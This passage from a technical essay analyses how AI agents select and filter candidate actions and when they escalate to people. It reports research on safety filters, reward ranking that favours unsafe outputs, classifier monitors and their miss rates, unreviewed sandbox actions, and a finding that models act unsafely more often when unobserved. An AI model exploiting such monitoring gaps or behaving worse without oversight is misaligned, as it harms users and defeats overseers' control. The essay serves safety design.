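With accurate risks, the two rules that account for usefulness make the best choice, B, which frees space at a 1% risk, while the lowest-risk rule picks A, which lists files. With understated risks, the lowest-risk rule still picks A, but D now passes the threshold. The weighted score still picks B. Understating every risk tenfold has the same effect as cutting the weight from 10 to 1, and B wins at any weight from about 0.71 to 67. With an original weight of 5, the same error would have led the agent to run D.

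A mistake about a single plan is more likely to change the choice. If the judge rates D's risk at 1.5% but is otherwise accurate, both rules that account for usefulness choose D. The lowest-risk rule chooses D only if the judge rates its risk below A's 0.1%.

### Filtering on predicted consequences

In SAFEPRED, the threshold guardrail by Chen and colleagues, a language model predicts what an action will change on the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task. The model then lists the written safety policies the action would violate, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.

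If no action passes the threshold, the model generates an explanation of the predicted problem, and the agent revises its plan before proposing new actions. The pseudocode limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens when they run out. If an implementer then fell back on the lowest-risk rule, the agent would run an action that had just failed the check.

The score depends only on the policies an action violates, so every action that violates none gets the same score. This is enough for a filter, but the lowest-risk rule would have to break a tie in most routine situations.

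Chen and colleagues tested SAFEPRED with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model. They took tasks from OS-Harm, which covers planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour on a desktop computer, and from WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages. They compared SAFEPRED with HarmonyGuard, which also gives the agent feedback but evaluates only the current state.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
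|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SAFEPRED | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent proposed only one action per step, so these results test filtering and regeneration, not choosing among several candidates. The breakdown by application implies that there were 100 OS-Harm tasks, so the difference between 93% and 99% is six tasks. A language model judged whether each run had followed the policies.

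The guidance probably explains much of the gain in completed tasks. Two defences that only added safety instructions to the agent's prompt lowered completion on OS-Harm to 16% and 17%. The quality of the predictions matters too. SAFEPRED used the large model Qwen3-Max for the results above. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate larger ones, the agent followed policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23% of them. With the large model, average token use rose from about 133,000 to 248,000, and average running time rose from 79 to 233 seconds.

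### When ranking by usefulness undoes the filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as the selection of a candidate that passes the safety check but is actually unsafe. The choice of D in the first table is an example. The paper separates safety hacking into contamination, the unsafe candidates that the filter lets through, and amplification, the extra chance of selection that ranking by usefulness gives them. On the disk task, the filter accepts three plans, including D. A random choice among them would select D a third of the time, while ranking them by usefulness always selects it.

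For "threshold, then most useful", they derive limits on how often this happens. Let a(x) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a usefulness score above x, and let b(x) be the same chance for an unsafe draw. With N independent draws, the probability of running an unsafe candidate is at least

(1 − a(x))ᴺ − (1 − a(x) − b(x))ᴺ

and at most

1 − (1 − b(x))ᴺ + (1 − a(x) − b(x))ᴺ

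The chance that an unsafe candidate wins is at least the chance that one or more unsafe accepted candidates score above x and no safe accepted one does, because an unsafe candidate must then win. It is at most 1 minus the chance that one or more safe accepted candidates score above x and no unsafe accepted one does. Both limits hold for every x, so we can try different values to find the tightest ones.

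Suppose the generator draws five candidates, each equally likely to be any of the five plans, and D counts as unsafe. If x = 0.85, D is the only accepted plan that exceeds x, and the lower limit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If x = 0, the upper limit is 68%. Drawing more candidates pushes both limits towards 100%.

A filter can be accurate on average and still fail to prevent an unsafe selection. If unsafe accepted candidates are sufficiently more likely than safe ones to get extremely high usefulness scores, the chance of selecting one approaches 100% as N grows, however rare they are. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a fraction ε of outputs is unsafe, passes the filter and scores slightly higher than everything else. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the usefulness score are both proportional to √ε, so both can be arbitrarily small, but the chance of selecting an unsafe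 output is still 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.1%, this chance is 0.8% with eight draws and 95% with 3,000.

Their simulation has three kinds of candidate. Safe ones that pass the filter make up 39% of draws, unsafe ones that pass make up 1%, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The safe candidates are more useful, with a true reward of 0.8 against 0.2, but the error in the reward score has a standard deviation of 1.0 for the unsafe ones and only 0.2 for the safe ones. When at least one candidate passed, the agent ran an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 draws, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

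Most agents draw far fewer than 8,192 candidates. With the same settings, the agent selects an unsafe candidate about 2% of the time with eight draws, which is no worse than with one, and about 10% of the time with 64. The effect also disappeared when both kinds of candidate had the same error in their reward scores. Unsafe selections then fell to zero by 32 draws, because more sampling helped the agent find the candidates that were actually better.

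To test the effect on language models, Wachi and colleagues used 893 harmful requests, 179 for calibration and 714 for testing. They sampled 256 responses to each request from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model ranked the rest. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour, then labelled the selected responses as safe or unsafe.

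| Reward model | Unsafe selections, one response | Unsafe selections, 256 responses | Unsafe response outranked a safe one, 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The filter, the responses and the safety labels were the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. With 256 responses, only unsafe responses passed the filter in 1.6% of cases for both reward models. In the remaining failures, a safe response also passed, but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher. Beaver gave more of its very high scores to unsafe responses, while Skywork gave more to safe ones.

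These percentages exclude requests for which the filter rejected every candidate. Such requests become rarer with more samples, so the percentages understate the growth in unsafe output. With ShieldGemma, another filter, unsafe selections under Beaver rose from 12.1% of answered requests with one sample to 14.8% with 256. The filter rejected everything for 14.2% of requests with one sample and only 1.3% with 256, so unsafe selections rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6% of all requests.

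The experiment concerns text written in reply to harmful requests, and the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so the rates for agents' actions could be quite different. But an implementer can run the same check by keeping the candidates and their risk labels fixed, changing the usefulness score, and counting how often a harmful candidate beats a harmless one.

The bounds require independent samples from a fixed distribution, so they cover one choice among separately drawn actions, or among complete plans the agent commits to in advance. They don't cover tree search, rewriting a plan after feedback, or a whole run in which each action changes what the generator proposes next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that feedback could make the amplification stronger, but don't measure this effect.

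### Limiting how strongly the agent selects

An agent can use the usefulness score without always taking the top candidate. Wachi and colleagues first clip the scores to a range of width R, then give each accepted candidate the weight

vᵢ = max(0, (uᵢ − c) / β)

where the code sets c so that the weights average 1. The agent picks an accepted candidate with probability proportional to its weight. A large β makes the choice almost random, while a small one brings it close to taking the most useful candidate. With β = 1 on plans A, B and D, the agent runs D 42% of the time, and the chance of harm is 6.7%. That is between the 5.4% of a random choice and the 15% of always running D.

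If κ is the share of the generator's accepted output that is unsafe, the chance of running an unsafe candidate is at most

κ + √((R/β) · κ(1 − κ))

This holds for any number of candidates. In the simulation, κ was 2.5% and R/β was 4, so the limit is 34%. The weights give a tighter limit here. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β = 5, so selection can multiply κ by at most five, to 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of draws.

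This kind of regularised selection, which pessimistic methods like that of Huang and colleagues also use, can't make up for a filter that accepts unsafe candidates. If a third of the accepted candidates are unsafe, even a random choice is unsafe a third of the time. Regularised selection also isn't always safer than taking the top score. With Skywork and 256 responses, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for ordinary ranking, because it relied less on a reward model that happened to favour safe responses.

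Jessica Taylor described a simpler version in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that are reasonably safe on average, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative,

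expected cost of the chosen action ≤ (expected cost of a base action) / q

The main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. But the base distribution must already be safe enough. If the base is a random choice among the five disk-space plans and q is 40%, the agent runs D or E and does harm 27.5% of the time, just under the limit of 29%. If the base is the three accepted plans and q is two thirds, it runs B or D and does harm 8% of the time.

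A similar limit applies to the lowest-risk rule. With n draws, the rule is at most n times as likely to choose a given action as the generator is to produce it in a single draw. The chance of harm therefore can't exceed n times the generator's own rate of harm, however bad the judge is. This is another reason to keep n small when the generator is already reliable.

These limits weaken over a long task because the ratios multiply. An agent that picks from the top half of its actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the base distribution.

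### A price or a cap on average risk

Choosing w for a weighted score by hand means deciding how much usefulness is worth a given risk. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead choose an acceptable average cost and calculate the weight from it. They score each response as

reward − λ × cost

where separate learned models supply the reward and the cost. On a small set of calibration prompts, they search for the λ at which the average cost meets the budget. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds it quickly.

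The calculation assumes soft selection, which picks each response with probability proportional to the generator's probability times exp(score/β). Chittepu and colleagues then use the same λ in best-of-n, which picks the response with the highest score. They report that this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods they tested that don't change the model's weights. But best-of-n isn't quite the same as soft selection, so the average cost can miss the budget even if the cost model is accurate.

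Even when the method meets its risk limit, that limit applies only to the average chance of harm across situations. If nine situations each have a 0.5% chance of harm and a tenth has a 15% chance, the average is 1.95%, which satisfies a limit of 2%. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that λ may be wrong if the prompts in use differ from the calibration prompts.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply a cap to each prompt separately. They add a safe fallback to the candidates, such as a refusal, and measure everything relative to it. If Mᵢ is how much more helpful candidate i is than the fallback, and Δᵢ how much riskier, a small optimisation program finds the probabilities πᵢ that

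maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

The agent then draws a candidate with those probabilities. The fallback has M = Δ = 0, so it satisfies any cap of zero or more.

Because the cap applies to the mixture and not to each candidate, it can allow much more risk for a small gain in usefulness. Suppose the judge knows the true risks of the disk-space plans, the fallback is to do nothing, with zero risk and zero usefulness, and T is 2%. Applying a 2% threshold to each plan and then choosing the most useful one left gives B, which has a 1% risk. The Safety Game calculation runs B 13 times in 14 and D once in 14, which uses the whole 2%. Average usefulness rises from 0.800 to 0.807, and the chance of harm doubles. The calculation in effect sets w to 0.71, the weight at which B and D score equally. Running the most probable candidate instead of drawing one at random would give B here, but in other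 cases it could exceed the cap.

In the paper's implementation, the risk scores are also logarithms of probabilities, so the cap limits the average logarithm. An equal mixture of two candidates with risks of 0.01% and 100% has the same average logarithm as a single candidate with a risk of 1%, but it causes harm about half the time.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ran one of the few direct comparisons with the pure lowest-risk rule. They used 440 harmful requests, each with 16 ready-made responses that people had labelled as refusals or unsafe help. All the rules used the same risk scores from Llama Guard. A language model rated how informative the safe refusals were on a scale from 1 to 3.

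| Rule | Safe responses chosen, out of 440 | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 436 | 1.99 |
| Filter at 50% risk, then most helpful | 284 | 2.02 |
| Filter at 10% risk, then most helpful | 392 | not reported |
| Safety Game, T = −2 | 419 | 2.11 |
| Safety Game, T = −10 | 436 | 1.98 |

The lowest-risk rule chose safe responses most often, and choosing the most helpful response under a loose threshold did worst. With a tighter cap, Safety Game gives nearly the same results as the lowest-risk rule. With the looser cap, it made 17 fewer safe choices, but its refusals were slightly more informative. Both caps are negative, so a response must look safer than the fallback, although the theory assumes a cap of zero or more.

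The paper's text reports an advantage of 81 safe choices over the best filter, based on 338 safe choices for that filter. The detailed results list 392 for the filter, which reduces the advantage to 27. The reported rates of unsafe responses are also hard to reconcile with the counts. The paper gives a rate of 15.7% for the lowest-risk rule, but 436 safe choices out of 440 would mean that only 0.9% were unsafe.

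Every request in this test called for a refusal, so the lowest-risk rule lost little by being cautious, unlike on the disk-space task.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than ε, lowering the cap by 2ε guarantees that the true risks stay within the original cap. The factor of two allows for errors in both the candidate's score and the fallback's. This works when errors are small, but if a judge occasionally rates a destructive script as harmless, ε has to be at least as large as that mistake, and the lowered cap would exclude almost everything.

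### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An implementer can also choose the threshold from recorded outcomes instead of trusting the judge's numbers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a general method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Suppose the implementer has m test situations, draws one candidate in each and finds out whether it would do harm. For each threshold t on a fixed list, let k(t) be the number of harmful candidates labelled at or below t. The implementer picks the highest threshold for which

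(k(t) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

In a new situation of the same kind, the chance that the next candidate is both accepted and harmful is then at most α. This holds even if the judge isn't calibrated and the errors don't follow a normal distribution. With a poor judge, the threshold has to be lower, so the agent accepts fewer candidates.

With a limit of α = 1% and 999 test situations, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful candidates. With 99 situations it may let through none, and with fewer than 99 no threshold qualifies. The limit is a share of all situations, including those where the agent rejects the candidate, so if the agent accepts only 10% of candidates, up to 10% of the ones it runs could be harmful.

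The guarantee assumes that the test situations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new generator, a new kind of task or an attacker who adapts to the judge breaks this assumption. If 5% of situations come from a new source where the agent accepts a harmful candidate 40% of the time, the overall rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. Successive steps in one run aren't exchangeable either, because each action changes the next situation. For long tasks, the implementer should therefore collect whole runs and count harm per run.

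Selecting among several candidates also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the implementer sets the threshold using one random candidate per situation, but the agent then draws five and runs the one with the lowest label. That candidate is no longer a random draw. The chance that at least one of the five is both accepted and harmful can be as high as 5α, so a 1% guarantee becomes a 5% guarantee. Taking the lowest label will often reduce harm in practice, but the original calculation doesn't prove this.

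Testing the selection procedure as a whole fixes this. In each test situation, the implementer draws five candidates, finds the one with the lowest label and records whether that candidate does harm. The threshold then determines only whether the agent runs it. The method requires that raising the threshold can add harmful runs but never remove them. This procedure meets that requirement, so the 1% limit holds again for the same generator, judge and number of candidates.

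"Threshold, then most useful" doesn't have this property. Raising its threshold can replace a harmful choice with a more useful harmless one, so harm can go down as well as up. An implementer can still get a guarantee by counting a failure whenever any accepted candidate is harmful, but this requires the outcomes of all five candidates and usually gives a much lower threshold. A provable limit on harm is therefore easier to get by choosing the candidate with the lowest label and running it only if it passes a tested threshold. Otherwise, the agent has to stop or hand the decision to a person.

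## Handing the choice to a person

Escalation means handing the decision to a person. Each escalation takes that person's time and delays the task, and it prevents harm only if they notice the danger. An implementer therefore has to decide which actions justify escalation.

### When asking is worth the cost

The standard starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, such as character readers, that can decline to classify an unclear input. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of t, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than t.

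Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, but a person who reviews an agent's action can also get it wrong. Let p be the chance that the action does harm, H the cost of that harm, c the cost of a review and m the reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer approves. Running the action without asking costs pH on average. Asking costs c, plus pmH for the harm the reviewer lets through. The agent should therefore ask if

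p(1 − m)H > c

With H = 10,000, c = 20 and m = 0.3, the cut-off is p = 20/7,000, or 0.29%. It would be 0.2% with a perfect reviewer, as in Chow's rule, and 2% with one who misses 90% of harmful actions.

Reviewers also block some harmless actions and keep the agent waiting. If b is the chance that the reviewer blocks a harmless action, B the cost of doing so and d the cost of the delay, the condition becomes

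p(1 − m)H > c + d + (1 − p)bB

With b = 10%, B = 100 and d = 10, the cut-off doubles to 0.57%. But d can be much larger. Suppose nobody will answer before morning, and a full disk has a 10% chance of causing data loss overnight, with the same harm H. Then d is about 1,000. Reviewing plan B, which deletes old temporary files, would prevent only 70 of expected harm, so the agent should delete the files without waiting.

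The formula needs a calibrated probability, not just a ranking, because the agent compares p with a fixed cut-off. A judge that understated every risk tenfold would put B and C at 0.1% and 0.2%, so the agent would run them without asking.

An implementer who has only word labels can measure how often chosen actions with each label do harm and use that rate as p. In the earlier example, where a low label left a 2.0% chance of harm, p is seven times the cut-off, so the agent should ask about every action, even those labelled low. But people asked at every step are likely to become less careful, which raises m. The cost of harm also differs between plans. If losing temporary files cost 500 instead of 10,000, the cut-off for B would be 5.7%, and the agent could run B without asking.

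### Four triggers for a request

Without a reliable p, an implementer can use a simpler trigger. The table shows the results of four such triggers on the disk-space plans when the judge has wrongly labelled plan D, running the cleanup script, as low risk.

| Trigger | Result on the five plans | Does the person get to see D? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest label is above "low" | No request, because A, B and D are labelled low | No |
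| Two judges disagree | A request about D if only one judge has read the script | Sometimes |
| The action can't be undone | A request before B, D or E | Yes, if unknown scripts count as irreversible |
| The top candidates tie | A request to choose among A, B and D | Yes |

The first trigger helps when every candidate looks bad, for example when the generator produces only C and E. It can't catch a candidate whose risk is wrongly labeled low, because it relies on that same label.

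Disagreement between two judges can reveal a harmful candidate that one of them missed, but only if the other didn't miss it too. If the errors of the two judges in the earlier Bayes example overlapped as much as Kohli measured, the second would miss about 48% of the harmful candidates that the first missed. The judges would also disagree on about 19% of the harmless candidates, so many of the requests for a person to decide would be unnecessary.

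Ties expose D here, but they are too common to be a practical trigger for asking a person. At the 97% rate calculated earlier, the agent would ask about 34 times in a 35-turn task.

Among the criteria for handing a choice to a person, reversibility has the most support in published guidance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking a person to confirm when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

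In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes. R0 covers read-only calls, R1 covers changes that the agent can restore exactly, and R4 includes sending content to outsiders, which nobody can take back. Their software requests approval for calls in R2 and above. It puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4, so an unfamiliar cleanup script would trigger an approval request whatever its risk label.

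They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their software would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web browsing as a possible leak. Each method would have made about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Since nobody answered the requests, we can't tell from the replay how much harm the requests would have prevented.

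Deciding what can be undone also takes judgment. When Sufi used AI assistance to review a sample of the tools, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft classification, and most of the others were more cautious than the draft. An agent can sometimes make an action reversible by saving a copy first, but a copy on the same disk would use up the space the agent is trying to free.

Suppose the agent follows the lowest-risk rule with random tie-breaking and asks a reviewer only if the chosen plan can't be undone. It runs A without asking but asks about B or D. If the reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions, the chance of harm falls from 5.4% to 1.6%.

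An implementer could instead let the agent decide when to ask, but agents don't reliably become more careful when nobody is checking. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. In 52.3% of the cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely in the rewritten one.

Implementers can also measure where review helps. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses randomised experiments to estimate, for each tool, how reviewing its calls affects an agent's task score. For an agent built on the small model GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to a tool that constructs timestamps raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). Few implementers would have picked that tool by looking for dangerous actions. To use this method for safety, they would have to measure harm instead of task score, which takes far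 more runs if harm is rare.

### How well people review requests

The 30% miss rate used so far may be too optimistic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

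A miss rate of 86.4% raises the cut-off in the escalation formula from 0.29% to 1.5%. On the disk-space plans, asking before irreversible actions would lower the chance of harm only from 5.4% to 4.6%. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic review is better.

That automatic review, a classifier, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so asking them about those would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. They approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so most of the protection would have been lost if the system had sent all 937 to them as ordinary requests instead. An implementer should therefore measure m on the kind of action the agent will escalate, since a reviewer's average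 miss rate can be misleading.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, although 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

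Yan's participants were no more careful when they had fewer requests to review. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant. This group approved 46% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to develop. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task.

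Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without showing its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may show only a routine-looking name, but the script can contain anything, as with plan D.

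Showing the contents doesn't guarantee that people read them. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* reports on a one-minute browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Across more than 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. The command that players missed most often ran a malicious script, and two thirds approved it even though the script was printed above the request. The game was not a controlled study, but it suggests that reviewers under time pressure may judge a script by its name.

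Experienced users may rely more on interrupting the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it can't undo a completed deletion.

Evidence on whether a displayed risk label sways the reviewer comes from other settings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of risk warnings in chatbots, users rated most warnings about overconfident answers helpful, but direct scrutiny of the answers didn't increase significantly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people tend to trust AI systems more than they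 should. A reviewer who sees "low" beside plan D might therefore be less likely to open the script.

### Automatic review with a person as backup

Claude Code's auto mode uses the classifier from Anthropic's experiment. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading files or editing files inside the project run without classification. Most other actions go through a first check that quickly allows or blocks them, and it is set to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a second check reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

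When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. If it repeatedly fails to find an acceptable action, reaching three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If no user is available, the system ends the process.

| Test set | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
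| Data leaks missed, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

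The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps malicious text in files from reaching it. The classifier can therefore read a script the agent wrote during the session, but not one that was already on the disk. So it might have to judge plan D by its command alone, although Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment.

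The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the later 89% result, agreed that automatic review is better than constant requests, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. The classifier may do worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the scope or risk of the action unspecified. According to Yan, the study found that automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

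OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that confines its commands to permitted folders and blocks network access. A separate agent reviews any action that would go outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

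In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went too far in trying to complete a task and 99.3% of those caused by malicious instructions. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added other attacks, including destructive deletions and data tampering, that rate fell to 90.2%. They say the additional misses were mostly cases that weren't serious enough to block.

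The reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox. If the cleanup script and the backups are both in a folder the agent may edit, D runs without review. An implementer can protect the backups, whatever the judge or user decides, by keeping them outside the folders the agent can change.

### Learning when to ask

The escalation formula uses one miss rate for every action, but people are better at spotting some dangers than others. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system on records of both its own mistakes and the person's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the system hands a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

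Suppose two actions each have a 1% chance of harm. One deletes a folder of photos, and the user would miss the danger 10% of the time. The other runs a complicated script, and the user would miss the danger 90% of the time. With H = 10,000 and c = 20, the cut-off for asking is 0.22% for the photos and 2% for the script, so under the formula the agent asks about the photos but not the script. Running the script is still unsafe because its expected harm is 100, so the agent should look for another candidate, ask someone who can read the script, or stop.

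To estimate these miss rates, the implementer needs records of people's decisions on actions whose outcomes are known. The records also have to reflect normal working conditions, because a system trained on the decisions of rested reviewers will hand too many choices to tired ones.

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method, conformal prediction, to decide when a robot should ask a person. The robot's language model lists several possible next steps and assigns each a probability of being what the user wants. The implementer sets a cut-off using test tasks with known answers, and the robot discards any step with a probability below it. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

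For example, an implementer has 99 test tasks and permits an error rate of 10%. The implementer records the probability the model gave to the right step in each task and sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest of these values. In a new task of the same kind, the right step then stays on the list at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives B a probability of 0.5 and D 0.3, both remain and the agent asks. If it gives D 0.9, only D remains and the agent runs it without asking. The guarantee allows the action the user wants to be excluded in up to 10% of cases, and it doesn't cover whether an action is safe. Like conformal risk control, it requires new tasks to resemble the test tasks. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave the right step at any point, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

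Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac give the model written reasoning about similar past tasks before it assesses the options. They report that this shortens the list of options while keeping the statistical guarantee. The equivalent for the lowest-risk rule would be a better judge that more often leaves one clearly safe plan.

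### What the person should see

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting a request. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contains raw invoice data that the agent copied several steps earlier.

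| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The final version contains the same facts as the full log but connects them in one statement, for example by saying that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of its improvement over the short description came from the added information. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they may be less alert.

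A fuller request takes longer to read, so it isn't worth using for every action. If a short request counts as a loss of 20 and the loss rises in proportion to reading time, a request that states the consequence counts as a loss of about 41. With H = 10,000 and the miss rates in the table, the fuller request is worth the extra time only if the chance of harm is above about 0.7%. Below about 0.4%, even the short request isn't worth sending.

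Hossain and colleagues showed one proposed action at a time, so they didn't test whether seeing the alternatives helps. On the disk-space task, a user who saw B next to D might notice that B is almost as useful and doesn't involve an unknown script. But a user given a list can assume that one of the plans must be acceptable, so the list should include the option to reject them all. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may object to plans for reasons other than safety, but they seem to engage more when the agent asks how to approach a task.

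Showing the user the judge's reasons is riskier than showing the facts behind them. If the judge wrongly classifies the cleanup script as routine, its explanation will pass that mistake on to the user. The consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues used describes what the action would do and links to the recorded events, but doesn't include whether the action is allowed. For D, the request could list the files the script would delete and include whether other copies exist. If the system couldn't read the script, the request should include that too.

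If the script changes after the user approves it, the agent has to ask again.
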